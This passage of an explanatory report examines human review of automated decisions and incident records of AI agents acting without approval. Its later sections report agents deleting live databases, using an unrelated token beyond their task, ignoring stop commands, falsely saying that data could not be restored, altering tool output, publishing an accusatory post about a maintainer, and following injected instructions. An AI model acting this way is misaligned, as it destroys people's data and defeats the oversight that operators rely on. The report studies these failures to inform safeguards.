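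The time reviewers have also matters. The Pakistani physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still accepted wrong advice, while the doctors who signed Cigna's denials in batches reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each. People also defer more when an answer is hard to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. A reviewer with five minutes to check a denial against 200 pages of records has little choice but to trust the program's summary.

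Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them after approving many that were fine. It can develop even in someone who distrusts the software, because the number of requests wears them down. Experiments rarely measure it. Most of the doctors in these experiments judged no more than 50 cases, whereas a claims reviewer may see thousands. The high override rates for hospital drug alerts are consistent with approval fatigue but do not measure it, since many of those alerts were false.

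*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials use written cases or structured tasks rather than consultations in which the doctor is still gathering information. In a real consultation, the doctor can examine the patient or ask another question, which may expose an error that a written case would hide, but the doctor is also busier.

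### Do doctors lose the skill to check?

A reviewer who relies on software for long enough may lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. The best-known evidence is an observational study of an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced the tool in late 2021, it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

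The study compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. The rate fell by six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

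Nobody randomised the introduction of AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection. Adenoma detection was also lower in later examinations that used AI, at 25.3% of patients compared with 28.4% in the earlier period, though chance could explain that difference. If AI helps detection at all, this lower rate suggests that lost skill is not the whole explanation.

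A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after its removal. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors did so in 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards, but their rate afterwards was not significantly higher than before AI once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

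The two results can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish doctors may have looked less carefully because they were used to having help, and that habit could disappear once they stopped using AI. The Norwegian study was also not randomised, used a different measure and may have been too small to detect a modest loss. Neither study followed doctors who had used AI for many years or had trained with it from the start.

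### Designs that raise detection

Reviewers can be asked to reach their own answer before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an online experiment with 199 people, found that designs that made people answer first, wait for the AI's advice or ask for it reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, but still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that physicians did better with an AI's opinion than with conventional resources, whether they saw it before or after forming their own.

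Judging first also requires the reviewer to do the whole task, so automating it saves the operator little time. The extra work may be worthwhile for a $2 million payment or a decision to end someone's hospital care, but few operators will do it for every claim.

Another approach is to direct attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a rating from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

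The result is promising, but real errors may be harder for the other models to catch. The researchers inserted the errors in this trial, so the three models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When a model makes its own mistake, other models often make it too, and the traffic light may then be green. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it does not show which one helped.

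Operators can also seed the queue with known errors and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto scans of real bags. In later baggage experiments, Wolfe and colleagues reduced misses by giving people short bursts of images with many targets and immediate feedback. This is untested for insurance claims and payments, but operators can also use seeding to measure d, the share of errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 120 of 200 seeded errors, the operator knows that they catch roughly 53% to 67% of errors like those. The seeded errors must resemble real ones, and the system must block any that reviewers miss.

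A randomised trial directly supports using fewer but harder stops. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*, Strom and colleagues (2010) assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to a near-hard block or the usual practice when they ordered two drugs that interact dangerously. The system used a fixed rule. Clinicians did not reorder the drug in 57% of alerts with the block and 14% without it. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. An operator who makes a stop harder therefore needs a fast way to release the cases it stops by mistake.

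### Who gets the blame

Reviewers may also follow software to protect themselves. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge, as jurors, a doctor whose patient had been harmed. The cases varied in whether an AI system recommended standard or unusual care and whether the doctor followed the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, jurors judged a doctor who followed the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection.

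*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient if the AI had found the bleed, compared with half if the AI had missed it too. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the difference. Real jurors also hear from experts and discuss the case, so the study is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

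A doctor who expects this reaction has a reason to follow the software even when it seems wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models this by adding a personal penalty for every departure from a recommendation. In the model, decision-makers follow the recommendation more often than the information in it justifies. A doctor might order an unnecessary test, for example, because missing a disease after the software had flagged it would look worse than missing it without a warning. Training staff to spot errors does not remove this penalty, but an employer could reduce it by protecting those who record a good reason for overruling the software.

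In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that organisations often place people where they will absorb the blame for a system they could not control. She compares these people to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver, except that they protect the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public account focused on those mistakes. Elish argues that automation had taken away the pilots' practice while leaving them responsible for the hardest moments. The autopilot did not use machine learning.

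Her argument explains why an operator may want a human reviewer who catches almost nothing, since the reviewer's signature can still shift responsibility away from the operator. But she draws on a few well-known accidents, which cannot show how common the pattern is. Regulators also do not always accept this shift in responsibility. They fined Citigroup's London broker for its missing controls, even though a trader had made the mistake.

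### When human review adds something

Elish's argument applies to people who have responsibility without control. A reviewer with time, authority and information that the machine lacks is in a different position. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises research on staff at a Pennsylvania child-abuse hotline who used an algorithm's risk scores when deciding which reports to investigate. A technical fault had miscalculated some scores, and staff were less likely to follow those. They could see other information about the family and were free to disagree with the score. This was an observational study of real decisions, so the staff did not know that anyone was testing them.

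The evidence on judges is more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that judges in one experiment followed a pretrial risk score's recommendations 70% of the time, but that several other studies found frequent overrides. In one 2025 study, only some judges did better than the algorithm, so the freedom to overrule it does not by itself ensure better decisions. To explain why those judges did better, the researchers looked at details such as a defendant's housing, the circumstances of the offence and a pretrial officer's advice.

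The three people who approved Citibank's mistaken payment also lacked independent information. A claims reviewer who phones a patient's nurse, for example, can notice an error that the program's output alone would not reveal. An operator can check whether its reviewers have this advantage by following a random sample of the cases in which they overrule the software and comparing the results with what it recommended.

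## What incident records show about AI agents that act without approval

A human reviewer can catch an error only if the software waits for the review. Many AI agents don't wait, because their users have let them delete files, change live systems or spend money without approval. Most of the public evidence on what goes wrong comes from incident databases and accounts by the people involved.

### How researchers chose 695 incidents

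The Carnegie Mellon study by Wang and colleagues draws on two public databases, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. Both collect published reports of AI systems that caused harm or controversy. The researchers searched for the names of 98 agent products, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates and read each one's sources. They excluded 255 because the system was not an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure had not arisen between an agent and the people dealing with it.

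The researchers checked a random 280 of the records the search had skipped and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, or a quarter of those in the databases. The databases are also incomplete. One had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both.

The researchers sorted the incidents by how much the agent did on its own. They classed 453 cases as low autonomy, meaning the user took part in each thing the agent produced. They classed the other 242 as high autonomy, meaning the agent took the lead while the user handed over the task, approved proposals or watched. The high-autonomy group covers both users who approve a plan before the agent carries it out and users who see only a summary at the end, so 242 is not a count of agents that acted without approval.

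An incident can appear in more than one row of the table.

| What went wrong | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| People could see the failure but had no time to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or take over, and failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| The user had too little means to pause or limit the agent | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
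| Nobody noticed the error before it had further effects | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| Nobody could effectively repair the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

The contrast is sharpest in the first row, where 54 of 60 cases involved high autonomy. Some of that follows from the definitions, since a user who takes part in every step usually has a chance to object. The 42 cases without effective repair divide almost evenly between low and high autonomy. At low autonomy, the problem was usually a statement, such as a chatbot's false claim that a German journalist had committed the crimes he reported on. Microsoft removed the claim, but it came back three days later. At high autonomy, the problem was usually something the agent had done, such as deleting a drive.

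Wang and colleagues warn that their counts cover only reported incidents and do not measure how often agents fail, and they draw no conclusion from the differences in size. The databases do not record the number of tasks, so the 54 cases could mean that agents are very safe, if they came from a billion tasks, or too unsafe to use, if they came from a thousand. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly recent, so comparing the two columns partly means comparing newer systems with older ones.

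### What the set-up leaves a user able to do

The study's main conclusion is that a person's ability to see, stop and undo an agent's mistake depends on the set-up as well as the model. The set-up includes how many steps the agent completes before a person is involved again, which accounts it can use, and whether a check comes before the step that matters. The agent that bought eggs for a journalist could do so because it had his card, and without a way to pay it could only have returned a list.

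This conclusion comes from comparing incident reports. Nobody ran the same model on the same task under two set-ups, which is the test the researchers recommend. For some harms the test is hardly needed, because an agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, however bad its judgement. Incident records can't show how much a better model would help in a loose set-up.

A stop command also has to work from wherever the user is. In one of the study's cases, an alignment director at Meta, who works on keeping AI systems under control, noticed at once when an agent called OpenClaw started deleting her Gmail inbox. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent carried on. By the time she got to her computer and shut the program down, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

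The researchers also doubt that approval steps are a general remedy. An agent may skip the step, or the step may be missing for the one operation that does the damage. The agent may inherit the access of the person who was supposed to approve its actions. Approval fatigue can also make the step useless.

### A database deleted during a clean-up

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was moving a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with the help of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. He described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and keeps a list, called a state file, of everything it has built. Grigorev already used Terraform to run a separate platform for online courses, and he put the new site in the same set-up to save $5 to $10 a month, although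 the agent had advised him to keep them apart.

Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the course platform as if it did not exist and began building duplicates. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the state file from the old computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources.

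The agent unpacked the old file and replaced the current one with it without Grigorev noticing. It then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command, because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. That seemed logical to Grigorev, since Terraform had created the duplicates, and he let it go ahead. But the old file listed the real course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, servers and automatic backups, which together held two and a half years of students' work.

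Terraform normally shows what it will delete and waits for a person to confirm. According to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, which skips that step. He wrote that by delegating these commands to the agent he had "removed the last safety layer". He had also never switched on deletion protection, an AWS setting that must be turned off before a database can be deleted, and he had no backups that Terraform could not delete.

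He teaches Terraform, and in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he called the episode embarrassing for that reason. He understood the task well but did not know that the agent had swapped the file. The confirmation screen could have revealed this by listing the course database among the things to be destroyed.

AWS support found a copy of the database that Grigorev could not see from his account, and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. To get a quick response, he had moved to a support plan that adds about 10% to his bill. He now runs every destructive command himself and keeps separate backups, and a program restores one each day to check that it works.

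Claude Code can be set to ask for approval before it acts. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that some programmers choose not to be asked, partly to save time. Grigorev's case is the clearest example of an operator giving up a working approval step for convenience.

### A freeze that existed only in words

Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, spent several days in July 2025 "vibe coding" an application, which means he described the software in ordinary language and an agent from the company Replit wrote it. The agent deleted the live database even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

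The freeze, which news reports described as a protective measure, consisted of instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr says Replit's system had no way to enforce a real freeze. It also did not separate the test database from the live one, and Lemkin's team had never imagined that they were the same. An operator who believes an agent is working on a test copy has little reason to watch it closely.

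The agent then told Lemkin he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and got it back, Fortune (2025) reported. He later said he should have challenged the agent's answer. The false answer could have been more damaging than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up or overwritten what was left.

Within days, Replit began giving each application separate test and live databases and keeping the agent out of the live one by default. This separation is a hard block and would have prevented the deletion. Replit also improved its restore function and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode amounted to an enforceable freeze.

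### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies. The agent was the programming tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the most capable models on sale. It deleted the database with a single command to Railway, which hosted the database. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

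The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do so, it searched for an access token, a code that works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

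The agent had written rules against running destructive commands unless the user asked. As a safeguard, Railway waited 48 hours before carrying out volume deletions that a person made on its website, and the user could undo them in the meantime. But the agent sent its command through an older programming interface, where deletion was immediate, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident.

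This is close to the comparison Wang and colleagues would like to see. Railway offered the same operation by two routes. A mistaken deletion was easy to undo on one and looked permanent on the other, and the difference had nothing to do with the model. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the older interface.

The two companies disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane says every Railway token had full powers and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice clear. On either account, PocketOS had given out far more access than it realised. It had also kept its backups in the same volume as the data, although Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

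On a Saturday morning, the rental companies found they had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything. A Railway spokesperson blamed much of the delay on a support engineer who thought a colleague was handling the request, according to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Railway then recovered all the data from backups it keeps elsewhere in case of disasters.

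Much of the publicity concerned a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. That text is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's own account is not enough to settle a claim. It cites an investigation of a breach at the AI platform Hugging Face, which found that agents had altered their tools' output in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. In the PocketOS case, the command that Railway received is much better evidence than the confession.

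### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

In December 2025, part of AWS stopped working for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. The Decoder reported that four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that Kiro had opted to "delete and recreate the environment". According to the records that Wang and colleagues used, changes to live systems normally needed sign-off from two people. Kiro had an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass this rule.

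Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It also said the same thing could have happened with any programming tool or by hand. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

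The two accounts agree on more than Amazon's wording suggests. Somebody mistakenly gave the agent too much access, and the agent used it to delete a working system. A person with the same access could also have deleted it, but might have paused first because customers were using it. Whether most engineers would have paused is unknown. Amazon's remedy requires a second person to review the action beforehand, which would help prevent careless mistakes by both engineers and agents.

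Accounts conflict over how often this has happened. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* cites a senior AWS employee who described at least two "small but entirely foreseeable" outages in which engineers had let AI resolve a problem without intervention. Amazon says the claim of a second AWS event is entirely false. Amazon's internal documents don't resolve the dispute. Nolan reports that in March 2026 a document for a meeting about outages on Amazon's shopping site listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

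None of these accounts mentions lost data, and the service came back. They also don't describe what the engineers expected Kiro to do, so we can't tell whether the engineers understood the task.

### Harm to outsiders and lost money

An agent can also harm people who have never dealt with its operator, like the stranger who lost a place on a waiting list. In another case Wang and colleagues describe, a coding agent built on OpenClaw submitted a change to a software project. The project's volunteer maintainer rejected the change because AI had written it. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping.

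The agent's task was to contribute code, not to write about anyone. Its operator could have required approval before it published posts, but the volunteer had no control over the agent. Deleting the post would not undo its effect on people who had already read it.

Other agents do harm because somebody tricks them. At a financial services firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request that looked like routine administration. The firm did not require approval for the export and logged it only after the data had left.

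The same can happen with money. In a 2025 case from the study, an attacker got into the dashboard of a cryptocurrency trading agent and entered deceptive instructions. The agent sent away 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200. This was theft, not a mistake by the agent, so it is weak evidence about how reliable such agents are. But the instructions waited in a queue before the agent carried them out, and nobody checked the queue. Such transfers are final, so any check has to happen before the money is sent. Requiring a person to approve every transfer above a few thousand dollars could have caught the thief's instructions, and could catch an agent's own mistake in the same way.

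### Did operators remove the stop too early?

The table separates the safeguards that the four operators removed from those that never existed and those that were in place but failed. These cases are often described as people removing a safeguard before the software had proved reliable enough to run without it.

| Case | Removed on purpose | Never built | Present but ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
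| Grigorev | His own review of each command | Deletion protection, separate backups | The agent's announcement of the "destroy" command |
| Replit | Nothing reported | A separate live database, an enforceable freeze | The written freeze |
| PocketOS | Nothing reported | A delay on the older interface, a limited token | The written rule against destructive commands |
| Kiro | Disputed | Mandatory peer review for live access | The two-person sign-off |

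Only Grigorev clearly removed a stop, and he says so. HMRC comes closer to this than Replit or PocketOS, because it dropped its employment check before suspending child benefit. In all four cases, at least one protection that could have prevented or limited the damage had never existed on the route the agent took.

This arguably understates removal. An engineer who types a deletion command by hand has to find the right password, look up the volume's name and think about what it contains. Those minutes give the engineer an unplanned chance to stop. Railway's older interface deleted data at once because it was built for scripts and engineers, and Abdelwahab observes that a person who runs a command knows why. When the customer hands the work to an agent, the pause disappears without anyone deciding to remove it.

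Advising operators to keep a stop until the evidence supports removing it would have helped Grigorev but not PocketOS, which did not know there was a decision to make. PocketOS needed to list everything the agent could reach, including through passwords left in other files, and to keep a recent backup where the agent could not reach it.

Operators can also understand a task and still be wrong about the state or permissions of their own systems. Lemkin did not know that he had only one database, Crane did not know what the token could do, and Grigorev did not know which file was in place. Grigorev's expertise in Terraform may even have made the agent's proposal sound more sensible to him.

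Better models should make some of these errors rarer. The agent at PocketOS guessed when it could have asked, and newer models may guess less. But that deletion involved what was then a leading model with explicit rules, so operators of today's leading models can't assume that their agents won't make similar errors.

### The data usually came back

Grigorev, Lemkin and PocketOS all recovered their data, according to their own accounts or their hosting company's, so these cases are weaker examples of permanent loss than the headlines suggest.

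The recoveries depended on copies that the operators did not know about or could not see. Grigorev's AWS account listed no backups, Replit's agent reported that none could be restored, and Railway's website showed PocketOS's backups as unavailable. In each case this initial information was wrong, and the operator got the data back only by persisting or by reaching the right person at another company, which operators can't count on.

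Recovery also did not undo every loss, because the rental companies had already spent Saturday without their booking records. Their customers had not chosen the agent and probably had never heard of it.

Users have little right to compensation from the companies that supply the agents. According to Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limited their liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A company that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400 under such a limit, even if the database it lost was worth more. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive promised Lemkin a refund, but as a gesture of goodwill.

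### What the databases leave out

Incident databases don't record cases where a firm removed the approval step and nothing went wrong. If a thousand firms let agents work without approval and 990 have no problems, a database can include at most the other ten. It also leaves out errors that a check caught before they caused harm. David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit told Nolan that an AI assistant had produced code that looked valid but would have brought down the company's database. The company didn't release the code, so there was no incident to record.

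The records therefore give some information about L, the size of a lasting loss in the cost formula, but almost none about p, the share of tasks that go wrong. They are also unreliable for estimating the repair rate. A firm that restores its files within five minutes has no reason to tell a journalist, which makes repair look rarer than it is. Errors that firms never notice also go unreported.

Counts also depend on who collects them and what they look for. Chandler cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which identified 698 cases of AI agents or chatbots taking covert, deceptive or unrequested actions between October 2025 and March 2026. Wang and colleagues found 695 cases in ten years of records. The two used different definitions and sources, so neither number can be used to tell whether agents are getting worse.

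Few of the published cases come from hospitals or insurers. Wang and colleagues give no breakdown by sector, but they say their sources may favour severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news. Software founders often describe their failures in public, sometimes within hours. Hospitals have to protect patients' privacy, and a patient who receives a wrongful denial may never learn that software was involved. The shortage of cases therefore doesn't show that agents are safer in those settings. With so few medical cases to study, lessons from deleted databases may not carry over to medicine, because harm to a patient can't be reversed by restoring a backup.

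Entries can also go out of date. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written summary for the organisation's incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" among the consequences. That matched what PocketOS knew in the first days, but the company later recovered all its data. A researcher who used such entries to count permanent losses would wrongly include it.

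### What a better incident report would record

The two databases that Wang and colleagues used do not record how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, or who bore the harm. The table gives these details for PocketOS as far as the published accounts allow. It also lists what the agent had access to, the latest state of the repair, and how many similar tasks went well.

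| Question | PocketOS |
|---|---|
| What had a person last asked for? | A routine task in a test environment |
| How many actions followed before the harm? | Not published |
| What could the agent reach? | Everything in the Railway account |
| Which stops were on that route? | None, only written rules |
| Could the user undo it? | No, but the hosting company could |
| Who bore the loss? | PocketOS, the rental companies and their customers |
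| What is the latest state of the repair? | Full recovery, according to Railway |
| How many similar tasks went well? | Not published |

An incident report should also record whether a missing stop had ever existed and, if so, who removed it and on what evidence. Without these details, nobody can test the claim about early removal on more than a few cases. Operators could answer the last question in the table from their own logs, and counting the errors their stops caught would show how useful those stops were.

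The logs have to be kept where the agent can't alter them, and they have to show what the user allowed. Hua and colleagues used three sets of test tasks to measure how well software can detect broken rules from such logs. With ordinary logs, it detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. When the agents also recorded permissions and other security-related details as separate data, instead of leaving them in the conversation, the figure rose to 79.8%, while false alarms rose only from 6.7% to 7.4%. The researchers assumed that the company supplying the agent had set up the logging correctly, and they tested only rules precise enough for a program to check, such as "never pay more than $500", and not vaguer ones such as "don't delete anything important".
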